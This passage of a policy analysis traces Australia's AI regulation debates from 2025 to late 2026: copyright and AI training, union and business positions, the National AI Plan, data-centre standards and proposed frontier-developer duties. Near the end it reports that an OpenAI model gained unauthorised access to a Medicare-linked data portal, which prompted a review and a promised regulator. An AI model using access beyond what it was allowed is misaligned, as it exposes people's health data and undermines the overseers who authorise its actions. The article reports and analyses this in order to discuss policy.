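When Ferguson asked Chalmers on 7.30 whether he had "completely dropped" the idea of an AI Act, he said the government was "working through those issues". He declined to say Husic was wrong and said he took Husic's views "very seriously", according to the Australian Treasury. Within a week, four government sources, including two ministers, told Sakkal that Labor was moving away from new laws and that Ayres was working on a lighter model based mostly on existing laws. If the sources were right, the choice was less open than Chalmers suggested, although Cabinet had not announced a decision.

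### Copyright and AI training

Developers copy books, articles, images and music, at least temporarily, when they train an AI model on them. In Australia they need the copyright owner's permission unless a "fair dealing" exception applies. These exceptions cover set purposes such as research, criticism, parody and news reporting. A text and data mining exception would also cover using software to find patterns in large collections of works, including for AI training.

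Scott Farquhar, co-founder of the software company Atlassian and chair of the Tech Council of Australia, led the push to change copyright law. At the National Press Club he called Australia's copyright laws "out of sync with the rest of the world", according to Capital Brief. He said that fixing them "could unlock billions of dollars of foreign investment into Australia", much of it for data centres. Capital Brief also reported that he said on 7.30 it would be wrong for a technology company to use Atlassian's intellectual property to compete against it, but fair to use it in something "transformational". That distinction would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because different customers might use the same model to cure a disease or to build a rival to Atlassian.

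The Productivity Commission compared the rules in several places:

| Place | Rule on text and data mining |
|---|---|
| Australia | No specific exception, though the one for research or study may cover some training |
| European Union | One exception for scientific research and another for general use |
| United States | No specific exception; courts decide case by case whether a use is "fair" |
| United Kingdom | Exception for non-commercial research only |
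| Japan | Broad exception for uses that treat works as data rather than as something to enjoy |
| Singapore | Specific exception, plus a general one for fair use |

Farquhar was therefore right that several comparable countries allow more than Australia does, but they have no common rule for it to match.

The commission asked for views on an exception without recommending one. It had supported broader exceptions in the past, and it stressed that a new one would still cover only "fair" uses. But its analysis gave Farquhar's investment argument little support. Australians could already use the large AI models, which were trained overseas, and the commission was unsure whether an exception would bring any of that training to Australia. It thought the change might matter more for smaller, specialised models, such as those research institutes and medical technology companies build.

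Australian copyright law covers only copying done in Australia, which also limits the creators' case. Keeping the law unchanged would not stop a company in California from training on Australian novels, but it would preserve creators' right to refuse or charge for training in Australia, and so help protect a licensing market there.

Creators and their employers treated the proposal as a threat to their income. In *Unions and media bosses align on protecting creative workers and their industries* (2025), the ACTU sided with news companies it normally bargains against. Michael Miller, executive chairman of News Corp Australia, defended the Copyright Act in a speech that Mumbrella published as *Newscorp's Michael Miller on 'the Big Steal'*. A screen directors' body called for a scheme to pay creators when AI companies use their work, according to AAP's *Australia to take 'sensible, middle path'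 on AI control*. Jonathan Harlen, a law lecturer at Southern Cross University, said an exception for industrial-scale data mining would be "unprecedented" in Australian law.

The Greens senator Sarah Hanson-Young accused the commission of failing to consult the creative industries (Region, 2025). But the commission had cited written responses from Creative Australia, the music rights organisation APRA AMCOS and others, though she may have meant that it had not met them.

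Ananda-Rajah rejected the charge of theft. She argued that people would still buy books and newspapers, and that Australian developers such as Maincode needed local material to build an alternative to ChatGPT. But Maincode's head, Dave Lemphers, opposed the change and said AI companies were already taking content without proper payment, according to Sakkal. Farquhar also faced doubts within the Tech Council. At one of its meetings, someone submitted a question describing the copyright campaign as "too narrow" and of use mainly to "a small segment" of members, Capital Brief reported.

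"We don't have any plans to change or weaken those copyright arrangements," Chalmers said on 7.30, according to the Australian Treasury. He also disputed Farquhar's economic argument, saying Australia could become a big player in data centres without changing copyright law. The opposition leader, Sussan Ley, wanted a stronger promise and called the government's language "very wishy-washy". She had a point, since a government with no plans to change a law can still change it later. But Chalmers had unions, media companies and Ley on the same side over copyright, which made it much easier to take a position there than on workers' control or an AI Act.

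The Productivity Commission later moved closer to Chalmers' position. In December 2025 it advised the government not to rush into changing copyright law. According to the commission's *On AI, Australia is finally asking the right questions*, courts in countries with copyright exceptions were hearing many challenges, so an exception was unlikely to give technology companies the clarity they wanted.

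### Whether anyone held the extremes

None of the unions, business groups or politicians in these disputes wanted to reverse technological change. Even the ACTU, which the Business Council accused of "trying to cut off Australia from global technology change", had opened its campaign by saying that Australia could "realise the potential productivity benefits of AI". It titled a September statement *Unions seizing the opportunities of AI and protecting the fair go* (2025). The Business Council had better grounds to worry about the effect of the ACTU's plan than about its aims, because some workplaces might never adopt AI if workers could withhold consent indefinitely.

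"Let it rip" came closer to being a position that someone actually held. O'Brien described himself as "pro-technology" and a believer in small government, and Capital Brief expected his party to take a more laissez-faire approach than Labor. But Ley, his leader, wanted AI companies to pay creators. In *Tim Ayres’ Early Christmas Present for the Unions*, published in December, the Coalition's Alex Hawke criticised Labor for not finishing its privacy reforms. Willox relied on existing bans on discrimination and misleading conduct, and even Farquhar thought some uses of other people's work were wrong. Davis and colleagues cited an overseas example of a "deliberately permissive" approach, Trump's federal government.

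Most participants described their own position as the middle ground, so groups that disagreed about the guardrails could each say they were following Chalmers. The Productivity Commission's interim report proposed pausing the guardrails, and the Business Council responded with *Productivity Commission provides the right middle ground on AI regulation*. The Human Technology Institute wanted to make the guardrails law and called its plan a "third way".

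Chalmers' contrast fits public opinion better than the policy debate. According to Evans, repeated surveys had found that most Australians feared AI would do more harm than good. Chalmers first drew the contrast on breakfast television, and many viewers may well have wished the technology would go away.

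## What the government did next, to December 2026

When the roundtable closed on 21 August 2025, Chalmers named ten "reform directions" for the government. The sixth was to make AI a national priority, according to the Australian Treasury. He then divided the follow-up work into tasks that ministers could do quickly and tasks that would take longer. The quick tasks included Ayres's national AI plan and a plan for AI in the public service. The decision on "one AI Act or using existing regulation" would take longer and would draw on a gap analysis.

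Chalmers had now committed to a gap analysis, after declining to do so two weeks earlier, but he set no deadline and did not say who would carry it out. Ayres was therefore likely to publish the plan before anyone had checked what existing laws missed.

*We are walking and chewing gum at the same time* (Middleton, 2026) reported that Steven Kennedy, by then head of the Prime Minister's department, told the roundtable that the government had tried to stop public servants from using personal AI accounts for work, but had failed because too many were already doing it. A year later, every department had a chief AI officer.

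### Agreement between unions and business

Chalmers said business groups and unions broadly agreed on recommendations "5 to 10", as he recalled the numbers, of a Jobs and Skills Australia study of AI. The first four did not have the same support from both sides. He was discussing skills, which the two sides can agree on more easily than workers' consent, because an employer can pay for retraining and still decide which systems to buy.

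Sally McManus said the ACTU had reached a copyright breakthrough with Scott Farquhar of the Tech Council on paying people whose work trains AI, according to Michael West Media's *Arts sector poised to benefit from AI content deal* (2025). By her description, the two sides had agreed only to try to develop a payment model. They had not settled who would pay, how much, or whether creators could refuse. Chalmers was more cautious the same day, saying people were "a little bit closer together" but not unanimous.

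McManus also softened her position on an AI Act, saying she still wanted one but a fair outcome mattered more to the ACTU than the mechanism. Innes Willox, whose employers' association had opposed the ACTU's plan, said there was more understanding in the room than he had expected, because business owners also feared AI could put them out of business.

On the roundtable's last day, the Commonwealth Bank reversed a decision to cut 45 call-centre jobs. It had introduced an AI voice bot that it said would reduce the number of calls, but now admitted it had been wrong to think the roles were unnecessary. The Finance Sector Union claimed a victory. The case is small, but it supports the ACTU's argument that employers can misjudge what AI will do and that workers may notice sooner. It also shows that a union could get a result without the new agreements the ACTU wanted, though at a large bank with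 an organised workforce.

### The National AI Plan

The government published the National AI Plan on 2 December 2025 and did not proceed with Husic's mandatory guardrails. Regulators would continue to rely on existing laws, such as those on privacy, consumer protection and discrimination.

An employer that used AI to scan CVs would have no new duty to tell applicants. An applicant who suspected bias could still complain under discrimination law, but would first have to find out that software had made or shaped the decision. Businesses did have voluntary advice from the National AI Centre, a government body. In October 2025 it had reworked the 2024 safety standard into six practices, including testing and human control, as Mills (2026) noted in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*.

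The main new safety measure was an AI Safety Institute with A$29.9 million in funding. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Ayres and Charlton gave it the job of evaluating emerging AI capabilities, sharing information and supporting timely action on risks. The institute could therefore warn ministers about a dangerous model, but would need the developer's cooperation or a new law to inspect the model closely.

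Researchers welcomed the institute but worried about its resources. Alexander Saeri, who studies AI risk at the University of Queensland and MIT, said it would need money for computing power as well as staff, according to Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI safety institute*. Another expert wanted a leader with "credibility in Silicon Valley" who could negotiate access to models. The government was slow to find a leader and had only recently appointed a general manager when Fraser (2026) wrote about the institute in late July.

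In the plan, the government chose existing law over an AI Act, which largely settled the question Chalmers had left to the gap analysis. It does not appear to have published an overall analysis to support that choice. Several departments had reviewed their own laws, but separate reviews can miss harms that none of them covers. They are also poorly suited to judging whether one law would work better than many, since each department looks only at its own laws.

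The Productivity Commission released its final report later in December, after the government had followed the commission's main interim advice by not proceeding with the guardrails. On copyright, the commission advised three years of monitoring, according to Mills. By then the government had gone further in creators' favour, saying it was not considering a text and data mining exception. The Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026) quotes the government's response to a Senate inquiry, which repeated this position.

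The Australian Government (2026) tabled that response on 1 April 2026, more than a year after the inquiry's final report of November 2024. The Senate committee had recommended a dedicated law for high-risk AI. The government organised its response around the National AI Plan's three goals of capturing the opportunity, spreading the benefits and keeping Australians safe. It addressed data centres first.

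### Albanese's mandatory standards

Data centres were also where the government first moved towards binding rules. In a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026, Albanese announced the Australian Standards for AI, a mandatory national framework. Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, in *AI in Australia's interests*, listed what operators of large data centres would have to do:

- underwrite their own new power supply;
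- pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, so that other customers' bills did not rise;
- cut their power use when the grid needed it;
- use water as efficiently as possible.

Operators would also have to be "net-generators", putting at least as much power into the grid as they took out, according to Gadens' *Prime Minister announces national AI regulation*. In return, the government promised one consistent set of rules and faster approvals.

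Middleton's account suggests that Albanese stepped in because states were competing for investment, technology companies were complaining about incoherent policy, and Labor was divided shortly before its national conference. Some in the party wanted minimal regulation and legal exemptions to attract leading AI companies, while others wanted tight limits on the technology. The two extremes Chalmers described had been hard to find among unions and business groups a year earlier, but milder versions of both now existed inside his own party.

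Albanese's reasoning was closer to Husic's than to Chalmers'. He said Australia had to set terms before companies built "whatever they want, wherever they want", because it could not reopen negotiations later. Husic had also wanted rules "up front". Andrew Charlton told Middleton that safety and opportunity were "fused" and that the government would succeed at both or neither. Chalmers had said a government could regulate too much or too little, which implies a trade-off. If Charlton was right, some rules would not reduce growth, because people would not accept the technology without them.

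However, the July standards mainly concerned the power and water that AI used, whereas the guardrails Husic had wanted would have regulated what AI did to people, such as job applicants. Data centres are easier to regulate than foreign software because they need Australian land, electricity and permits. This partly answers the objection that Australia could do little about AI companies based overseas, although a company could avoid the data-centre rules by training its models in another country.

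On the day of the speech, the government set up an Office of AI in the Prime Minister's department to coordinate the work. This moved the centre of AI policy away from Ayres's department and closer to Albanese. National Cabinet, where the Prime Minister meets state and territory leaders, endorsed consistent data-centre standards on 26 August, according to Mills. PM&C's consultation paper *Getting it right* (2026) sought views in September on AI training and large data centres. The government expected to put legislation to parliament in early 2027.

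Albanese and colleagues also said no company should train AI on Australian creative works "without the artist's control". This was a much stronger promise than Chalmers' statement that he had no plans to weaken copyright. But two days after the speech, Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026) described copyright reform as unresolved, and the Attorney-General was still consulting on how the protections would work. The hardest case was training abroad, which Australian copyright law does not cover. The government could try to require companies to respect copyright as a condition of building or selling AI in Australia, but had not said it would.

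A few days later, ministers including Ayres, Leigh and Charlton announced a separate set of safety priorities. The list included a digital duty of care, further privacy reform, AI safety at work and a framework for automated government decisions, according to Fraser, who welcomed the "renewed energy". These priorities were closer to the harms the guardrails were meant to address, but several were still subjects for consultation.

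On 16 July, the day after Albanese's speech, news reports said that Chalmers had instructed the financial regulators to avoid stifling innovation. In August 2025, he had said he might use formal statements of expectations to encourage regulators to better balance growth and risk. The two announcements are compatible because the standards applied to data centres, while Chalmers was addressing regulators of banks and other financial firms. Together, they show the government becoming stricter with companies that build AI infrastructure while urging regulators of some businesses that use AI to show restraint.

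### Chalmers a year later

Chalmers returned to AI in the Australian Financial Review on 1 September 2026. He again wanted Australians to be "beneficiaries, not victims", but he did not mention a middle path or regulating "as little as possible". He instead backed Albanese's standards, saying they would give businesses "the confidence to invest" and communities the safeguards they expected. In 2025 he had listed confidence as an aim without saying whether binding rules would help create it. He now said they would, as Husic had argued in 2024.

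In the 2025 op-ed, Chalmers had named particular dangers, but in the new one he referred only to "serious" and "substantial" risks. He no longer discussed which workers might lose out, though he said that work on measuring and managing the effects on jobs would inform the standards.

Chalmers' historical example was the British cotton industry, where workers went from spinning one thread at a time to operating machines that spun 400, and output rose tenfold in 40 years. This shows how much technology can raise production, but historians still argue about how soon ordinary British workers benefited, and benefits for workers are the harder part of his promise to deliver.

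Most figures in Chalmers' op-ed were about investment. He cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that spending on AI could add 0.3 percentage points to global growth in 2026, and a pipeline of Australian data-centre projects worth $150 billion by 2030, or about 5 per cent of a year's GDP. The comparison with GDP makes the spending look larger than it is, because it compares several years of investment with one year of output. Spread evenly over four years, $150 billion would be about 1.3 per cent of GDP a year. Much of the money would also go to imported chips and equipment, which add little to Australian production until they are used.

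Chalmers put more weight on new Treasury analysis, which called AI "the first substantive, credible global productivity growth accelerant in almost 2 decades". He said AI might do more than earlier technologies had to raise productivity in services, the growing part of the economy where gains are harder to find. Treasury found limited effects on the labour market so far, but expected them to accelerate and to differ between sectors, according to Grattan (2026), in *Can AI fix Australia's productivity flatline?*

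The limited effects so far fit Chalmers' 2025 view of jobs, but they are weak evidence about later effects if Treasury was right that the effects would speed up. Chalmers himself wrote that AI had advanced from early chatbots to systems that could solve problems in hundreds of steps.

The *Intergenerational Report* followed later in September. Chalmers had promised that AI would feature much more prominently than in the 2023 edition. Yet the report assumed productivity growth of about 1.2 per cent a year, the same rate a reporter had cited to him as Treasury's at the end of the roundtable, so AI had become a reason to keep the old assumption rather than raise it.

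Even so, a great deal depends on that assumption:

| Annual productivity growth | Rise in output per hour after 40 years |
|---|---|
| 0.8%, the recent twenty-year average | 38% |
| 1.2%, Treasury's assumption | 61% |

After forty years at the higher rate, an hour of work would produce about 17 per cent more than at the lower rate. If AI raises productivity less than hoped and nothing else makes up the difference, future governments will have a smaller economy to tax than Treasury expects.

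Peter Switzer, a financial commentator, criticised Chalmers for basing forty years of budget projections on AI. In *2065*, Switzer (2026) added that the gains might come at the expense of the workers Chalmers claimed to champion. This concern is reasonable. If a company replaces ten workers with software and produces as much as before, its output per hour rises, but the economy gains only if those workers find other productive work. The budget could suffer too, because income tax, much of it on wages, is the government's largest source of revenue. A productivity forecast alone does not show whether workers or shareholders will receive the gains.

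### The Medicare breach and a promised regulator

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access in June to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government commissioned a rapid review. Its proposed binding rules had until then mainly concerned data centres and copyright. In the breach, an AI system acted in a way its developer had not authorised, a kind of risk Chalmers had not covered in his 2025 op-ed.

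In August, parliament set up a committee on AI with members from both major parties. The committee wrote to Albanese in October. It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised for the breach and said the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

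On 10 November Albanese announced that the standards legislation would also cover "frontier" AI companies, which develop the most advanced models. A new regulator would enforce the rules with significant penalties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). He accepted all 18 recommendations of the Medicare review, including one that the government consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules.

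There would be six duties. They overlap with Husic's guardrails but apply to far fewer organisations:

| | Guardrails proposed in 2024 | Frontier duties announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI, and developers of all general-purpose models | Developers of the most advanced models |
| Managing risk and security | Yes | Yes |
| Testing | Tests and a compliance assessment | Independent evaluation |
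| Openness | Publish who is accountable and how the organisation will comply | Publish safety and security frameworks |
| Serious incidents | Deployers report failures to developers | Developers rapidly notify the government |
| Telling people about AI decisions | Yes | Not among the six |
| A way to challenge decisions | Yes | Not among the six |
| Human oversight | Yes | Not among the six |

The new duties are stronger on catastrophic and security risks, where independent evaluators might find a problem that a developer had missed or had a reason to play down. They do much less for a job applicant wrongly rejected by an AI system. As Mills pointed out, companies that only use AI would remain mainly under existing laws. The sixth duty, to update safety practices as standards evolve, had no direct equivalent in the 2024 list and reflects how quickly the technology was changing.

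The ACTU welcomed the government's plan in *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation*. Unions had asked for a national AI authority in 2025. The government had now promised a regulator, but it would be responsible for a small group of developers rather than every employer introducing AI.

The parliamentary committee published its final report in November, with more than 40 recommendations. According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, the committee had heard that staff often felt managers were imposing AI on them, and it asked the government to encourage earlier and more genuine consultation. This was much weaker than the compulsory agreements the ACTU had sought in 2025.

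On copyright, the committee wanted AI companies to pay creators for training on their work, with penalties for those that refused. Labor and the Coalition both supported a new way to compensate artists, but the music industry opposed any change to the law, according to Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026). APRA AMCOS welcomed the finding that creators should keep control of their work, but made clear that it preferred licensing in a piece headlined *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence*. Its caution is understandable, because a musician can refuse a licence or negotiate the price, whereas a compensation scheme could let companies use the music first and pay a set rate.

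None of this was law by late November 2026. When Albanese announced the frontier duties, the government had not published a bill, set the size of the penalties or defined the exact threshold for a frontier company. It still expected to legislate in early 2027. A narrower rule would start on 10 December 2026, requiring organisations covered by the Privacy Act to explain in their privacy policies how they used personal information in automated decisions that significantly affected people. Parliament had passed that rule in 2024, before Chalmers first spoke of a middle path. It would let a job applicant learn that an employer used software to make such decisions, but only by reading the privacy policy.
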